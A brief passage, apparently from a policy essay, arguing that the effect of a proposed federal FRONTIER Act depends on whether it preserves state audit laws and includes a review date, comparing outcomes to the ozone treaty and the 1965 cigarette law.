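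Whether that happens will depend on details that attract less attention than the choice of issue. A federal reporting law that leaves state audit laws in force and has a fixed review date would resemble the ozone treaty. If Congress weakened the federal duties in the July version of the FRONTIER Act during negotiations but kept its limits on state law, the result would look a lot like the cigarette law of 1965.
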